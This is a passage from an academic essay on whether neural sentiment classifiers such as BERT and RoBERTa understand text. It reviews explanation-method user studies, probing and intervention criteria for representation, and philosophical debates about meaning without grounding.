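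On film reviews, the students were right 62.7% of the time before they saw any explanations. Five kinds of explanation changed this by −1.9 to +3.8 points, with LIME changing it by +1.0. None of the changes was statistically significant, but the margins of error were 9 to 13 points, so a useful gain is still possible. LIME clearly helped the students predict the output of a different classifier, which classified people's incomes from tables of personal data.

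The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer. On film reviews, they gave LIME the highest average rating, 4.8 out of 7, though it had hardly improved their predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better after seeing explanations they rated highly. So the feeling that an explanation makes sense is a doubtful guide to whether someone has learned from it.

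One of their examples shows how an explanation can fail. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. It switched to negative when "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". LIME had listed all three original words but gave them weights below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91. Those weights give a reader no reason to expect that replacing the three words would reverse the label.

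In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. BERT was right 89.8% of the time and people only about 60%. Participants guessed how BERT would classify a review, then edited the review to change the classification, watching BERT's confidence change as they worked. They were not allowed to alter the experience that the guest described. After every two practice reviews with explanations, they were given a test review without any.

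Some participants saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients. Others saw word weights from a linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT, and some of these participants also saw a list of the 20 strongest words for each class.

| Explanation during practice | BERT's answer guessed correctly | Answers reversed, practice | Answers reversed, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
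| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Imitation model's word weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Word weights and list of strongest words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing BERT's answers, but the list of strongest words more than doubled the share of test reviews on which they could reverse the answer. Knowing a few words that push a classifier toward one answer is enough to manipulate it, but predicting its answer also requires knowing how all the words in a review combine.

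The DeepNLPVis experts gained knowledge of the first kind about "dvd" and "deceptively". It might help someone fool the classifiers. Nobody asked the experts to predict the classifiers' answers to new sentences, so it is unclear whether they could have described the classifiers' general behaviour.

### Three senses of understanding

People who disagree about whether BERT understands a review may have different things in mind.

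One sense of understanding is reliable behaviour. A system understands the sentiment of film reviews in this sense if it labels them correctly across the range of sentences a competent reader can handle, even when someone rewords or negates those sentences. Contrast sets and CheckList measure this directly, without inspecting the model's internals.

Another sense of understanding requires the right process, in which the system reaches its answer by using what makes the answer correct. For "The plot is slow and repetitive, but the cast is a joy", the system must register both the criticism and the praise and give more weight to what follows "but". The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would behave perfectly without any such process, by looking up every answer in an enormous stored table. Inspection matters most for this sense, because many different processes could produce the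 same behaviour on a finite set of tests.

The most demanding sense of understanding is a grasp of meaning beyond text. A reader of that sentence knows what it is like to be bored by a plot and can infer that the writer, on balance, recommends the film. Whether a network trained on text could have anything comparable depends on what meaning is, as well as on the network.

### From "encodes and uses sentiment" to "understands"

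The case for understanding can be written as four premises:

1. A probe can predict a text's polarity from the encoder's vectors.
2. The classifier uses this information, because changing it changes the answer.
3. The information concerns sentiment and not something that merely accompanies sentiment in the data.
4. A model that encodes and uses sentiment understands the sentiment of what it processes.

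Probes can recover sentiment from all three encoders, but this is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because a probe can learn most of the task from its training labels alone. There is less evidence that the encoders use this information, since the studies that removed or swapped a general sentiment direction tested GPT-2 and Pythia instead.

Whether the information concerns sentiment depends on the data. In the LSTM classifier trained on film reviews, "redeeming" took on a negative sense, which would count as knowledge of sentiment in a probe on film reviews. That negative sense would be wrong for a review that calls a hotel's breakfast its redeeming feature.

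The last premise, that encoding and using sentiment is enough for understanding, fails even if the others hold. Naive Bayes stores a number for how strongly each word is associated with praise, and changing those numbers changes its answers predictably. It therefore encodes and uses sentiment, but it doesn't understand film reviews. It relies on a table of word counts and can get "not terrible" right only by luck.

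A better premise would require the model to combine polarities as the sentence does, including under negation and contrast. The conclusion would then depend on the model and the construction. On CheckList's tests with a negation at the end of the sentence, RoBERTa was mostly right and BERT mostly wrong, so for this construction the argument has some force for RoBERTa and almost none for BERT. At most, the argument supports a claim such as "RoBERTa usually handles a late negation by changing the polarity of what came before", which falls short of showing that RoBERTa grasps meaning beyond text. Even this claim needs an intervention that nobody has yet done on RoBERTa.

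### From "relied on a misleading word" to "does not understand"

The opposing case also has four premises:

1. An attribution method gives a word such as "deceptively" a high score for the positive class.
2. The score is faithful, so the classifier did rely on the word.
3. The word does not express that class.
4. A model that relies on such a word does not understand what it processes.

Nobody checked whether the score for "deceptively" was faithful. It can also be hard to decide whether a word expresses a class, as "dvd" shows.

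Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion is far too broad for the evidence. If the classifier had judged all 36 training items containing "deceptively" by that word alone, it would have got only one wrong. That is little evidence of how it handles the tens of thousands of items without the word.

The same kind of search also found a suspect word, "dvd", in BERT. Since such words appear in both the weaker and the stronger classifier, finding one can't show that only the weaker classifier lacks understanding.

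Correct answers reached through the wrong cues make a stronger case against understanding. On the causal-reasoning dataset COPA, a RoBERTa model that never received the statements still did better than chance. It could not have done so by understanding how the answers relate to the statements, so for the items it got right, a correct answer is no evidence of the right process.

But a model that uses a cue may also have a better method. When balanced training made the cues in COPA useless, RoBERTa's accuracy on items without cues barely changed, so it evidently already had another way of solving those items. The premise that relying on a misleading word rules out understanding is therefore false as a claim about the whole model. It is more plausible as a claim about a single answer that the cue alone produced.

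People also use cues when choosing a film. They may glance at a review's star rating and first few adjectives and nearly always judge correctly whether it is favourable. This doesn't show that they can't read, because a reader who goes on to the full text will usually notice if it contradicts the stars. A fair test therefore puts the cue in conflict with the text. The experiment with planted actors' names did this, and the names often reversed GPT-2's answer. A competent reader would not read a favourable review as unfavourable because of a name, so this result counts against understanding in the sense of using the right process. Neither "deceptively" nor "dvd" has been tested this way.

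### When a vector represents sentiment

Both arguments only briefly cover the step from "the vectors contain information about sentiment" to "the vectors represent sentiment". In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three criteria that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns each into an experiment. The criteria apply to a set of vectors, such as those a layer produces for all the sentences of a task, and to a property of the sentences. Harding gives sentiment as an example of such a property.

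The first criterion is that the network carries information about the property, so that a probe can predict it on sentences outside the probe's training data. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the best case for stopping there. If representing something is just carrying information about it, as smoke does about fire and a thermometer does about temperature, language models face no special barrier to representing things. But networks also carry information they don't use. Ravichander and colleagues, for example, found that networks encoded verb tense even when their task never required it.

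Harding's second criterion is therefore use. An experimenter reduces the information in a vector $h$ with some change $a$, leaves everything else in the vector alone, and checks that the output gets worse. Reducing the information means making the probe $g$ less certain,

$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy. If the probe gave "positive" 90% before the change and 60% after it, entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.97 bits. This has to hold for every probe that is a plausible stand-in for how the rest of the network extracts the information. Probes for other properties, such as topic or tense, must give nearly the same predictions as before.

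Removing sentiment must also make the output worse in the expected way, by leaving the model about equally likely to output "positive" or "negative", not by pushing it towards an unrelated word. Pythia comes close to meeting this condition, since removing its sentiment direction lowered its accuracy towards chance. Tigges and colleagues compared this result with removing random directions, but that comparison doesn't show that information about other properties survived.

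The third criterion is that a vector can misrepresent the property by carrying the wrong information about a particular sentence, and that this should explain an error. To test this, the experimenter takes a sentence that the model got wrong, corrects the information in the vector and sees whether the answer improves. A good candidate for BERT would be "I expected the meal to be terrible, but it wasn't". If correcting the polarity in a middle layer fixes the answer, the vector misrepresented the sentence, and if it doesn't, the error has another cause.

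None of the sentiment studies discussed here ran that test. Tigges and colleagues could not have run it on their pairs of SST phrases, because they had dropped every phrase the model misclassified. Not everyone thinks the test is needed. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) keeps close equivalents of information and use but finds misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also omits misrepresentation, and objects to defining representation relative to a task. For a sentiment classifier, the test seems worth keeping, because it could show whether an error began in the vectors or in what the later layers did with them.

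Sentiment poses an additional difficulty because the property being inspected can be the same as the answer the model is asked to give. In one of Harding's examples, the property is a word's part of speech and the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, so finding that one affects the other is a discovery. When the property is a sentence's sentiment and the task is to report it, changing the property in the top layer changes the answer almost by definition. The criteria are more informative when applied to the things that determine a sentence's sentiment, such as the polarity of one word or whether a negation applies to it.

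Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition. They apply to parts of a network and do not settle whether the network as a whole understands anything.

### Features, rules and a mixture of mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) try to connect such findings with understanding. They start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and distinguish three levels of understanding.

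Conceptual understanding requires an internal feature that responds to many expressions of the same thing. The main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a text-generating model from 2024, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses are only to that bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature is therefore sensitive, specific and causally effective. Understanding the state of the world requires connections between features that correspond to facts. Principled understanding requires a compact procedure that covers a whole class of cases. A small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 first memorised its training examples, then developed a general method, based on rotations around a circle, that also worked for sums outside those examples.

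Beckmann and Queloz cite the sentiment direction of Tigges and colleagues as one example of such a feature. It responds to both "incredible" and "enjoyed", and changing it changes the model's answers. It is less certain how specific the direction is to sentiment. For BERT and the ELMo-based classifier, the evidence on this is mixed, since words such as "dvd" seem to have counted as negative.

A principle of sentiment would be something like "a negation reverses or weakens the polarity of what it applies to", with one mechanism applying it to any word. The best behavioural evidence for a rule of this kind comes from sentences with contrast, because the classifier with ELMo vectors already mostly followed the rule for "A but B". BERT's failures on negation count against a single general mechanism, because BERT failed far more often when the negation came at the end of a sentence than in phrases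 such as "isn't bad".

Those failures may have another explanation. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, from memorised fragments and crude shortcuts to general procedures. A model can therefore fail even when it has a good mechanism for the task. In work they cite on logical inference, a model had a circuit that correctly processed the form of an argument, but other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the content sometimes overrode it.

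BERT might likewise have a working mechanism for late negation but give more weight to the strongly negative word "terrible", or it might have no such mechanism. These possibilities can't be distinguished from behaviour alone, but they could be by inspecting the vector for "terrible" in each layer. If the vector moved to the positive side in some layer and the classifier still answered "negative", BERT would have applied the negation, but it would have been outweighed. If the vector never moved, there would be no sign that BERT had applied the negation to the word.

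Finding a good mechanism in a model doesn't show that it produced a given answer, and finding a shortcut doesn't show that the model has nothing better. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people also rely on shortcuts, but they think people have a distinctive ability to override them and to look for simpler principles that cover more cases. They conclude that, because language models do this much less, even real understanding in a model doesn't justify the trust we would place in a person who understood. Their evidence comes from text-generating models, so applying it to ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa is an extrapolation.

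### Whether text alone can teach meaning

None of this would be enough for Bender and Koller (2020). In *Climbing towards NLU*, they define meaning as a relation $M\subseteq E\times I$ between expressions $E$ and the communicative intents $I$ that people use them to convey, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. Intents are about things outside language, such as a window that someone wants opened. They argue that a language model has no signal from which to learn this relation, however much text it is trained on, because its training data consist only of expressions.

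They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. By listening to two people's messages, it learns to predict replies well enough to take one person's place. It handles small talk, but when the other person describes a coconut catapult, it can't build one because it has never connected the words "rope" or "coconut" with any object. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful answer. Any meaning she found in its earlier replies was meaning she had supplied herself.

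The two outputs of a BERT classifier fine-tuned for sentiment correspond to two rows of a matrix. People call one output "positive" and interpret it as meaning that the writer liked the film. Nothing inside the network would be different if they used it to sort texts into "type 0" and "type 1" instead.

But Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They allow that a system trained on data that go beyond form, such as reading tests with marked answers, might learn some aspects of meaning. SST's labels also go beyond form, because they record how readers reacted to each phrase. The argument therefore applies in full to a frozen ELMo or RoBERTa, but not to a classifier fine-tuned on SST. Bender and Koller remain cautious about such systems because BERT had turned out to exploit accidental patterns in other labelled datasets. They say BERT has probably learned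 something about meaning, but only an incomplete reflection of it.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on a link to objects. The word "justice" refers to no object, and people can think about a perpetual motion machine although none can exist. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be too small to see, because its role in paying for and delivering a letter is what makes it a stamp. On this view, a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. Text carries traces of those relations because people who had the concepts wrote it.

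Sentiment words suit this reply well. "Tedious" doesn't name an object, and much of its meaning lies in its links with slowness, boredom, looking at one's watch and not recommending a film. A network could learn many of these links from text, though it would still lack any link to the experience of boredom. Piantadosi and Hill agree that perception and action would make a model's concepts richer. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and meaning as something a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

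*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further replies. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that has used the name, and that language models may inherit reference in much the same way. Pavlick argues that the question is empirical and that studying the models' representations should settle it. In a 2022 survey, researchers in language processing were about evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

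The two sides disagree about whether inspection is relevant at all. Bender and Koller hold that the nature of the training data is enough to decide whether a system understands, without inspecting the network. Piantadosi and Hill hold that training data and architecture can't decide this, and that the only way to find out what a word means in a system is to examine how the system's internal states relate to each other.

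A sentiment probe shows only that "tedious" falls on the negative side of a boundary, as "offensive" and "overpriced" do. Evidence of the kind Piantadosi and Hill have in mind would also have to show that the model distinguishes these words, for example by linking "tedious" to length and "overpriced" to money. Fine-tuning on two classes does little to preserve such distinctions. A frozen encoder may therefore represent the meaning of "tedious" better than the fine-tuned classifier built from it, even though the classifier predicts sentiment more accurately.
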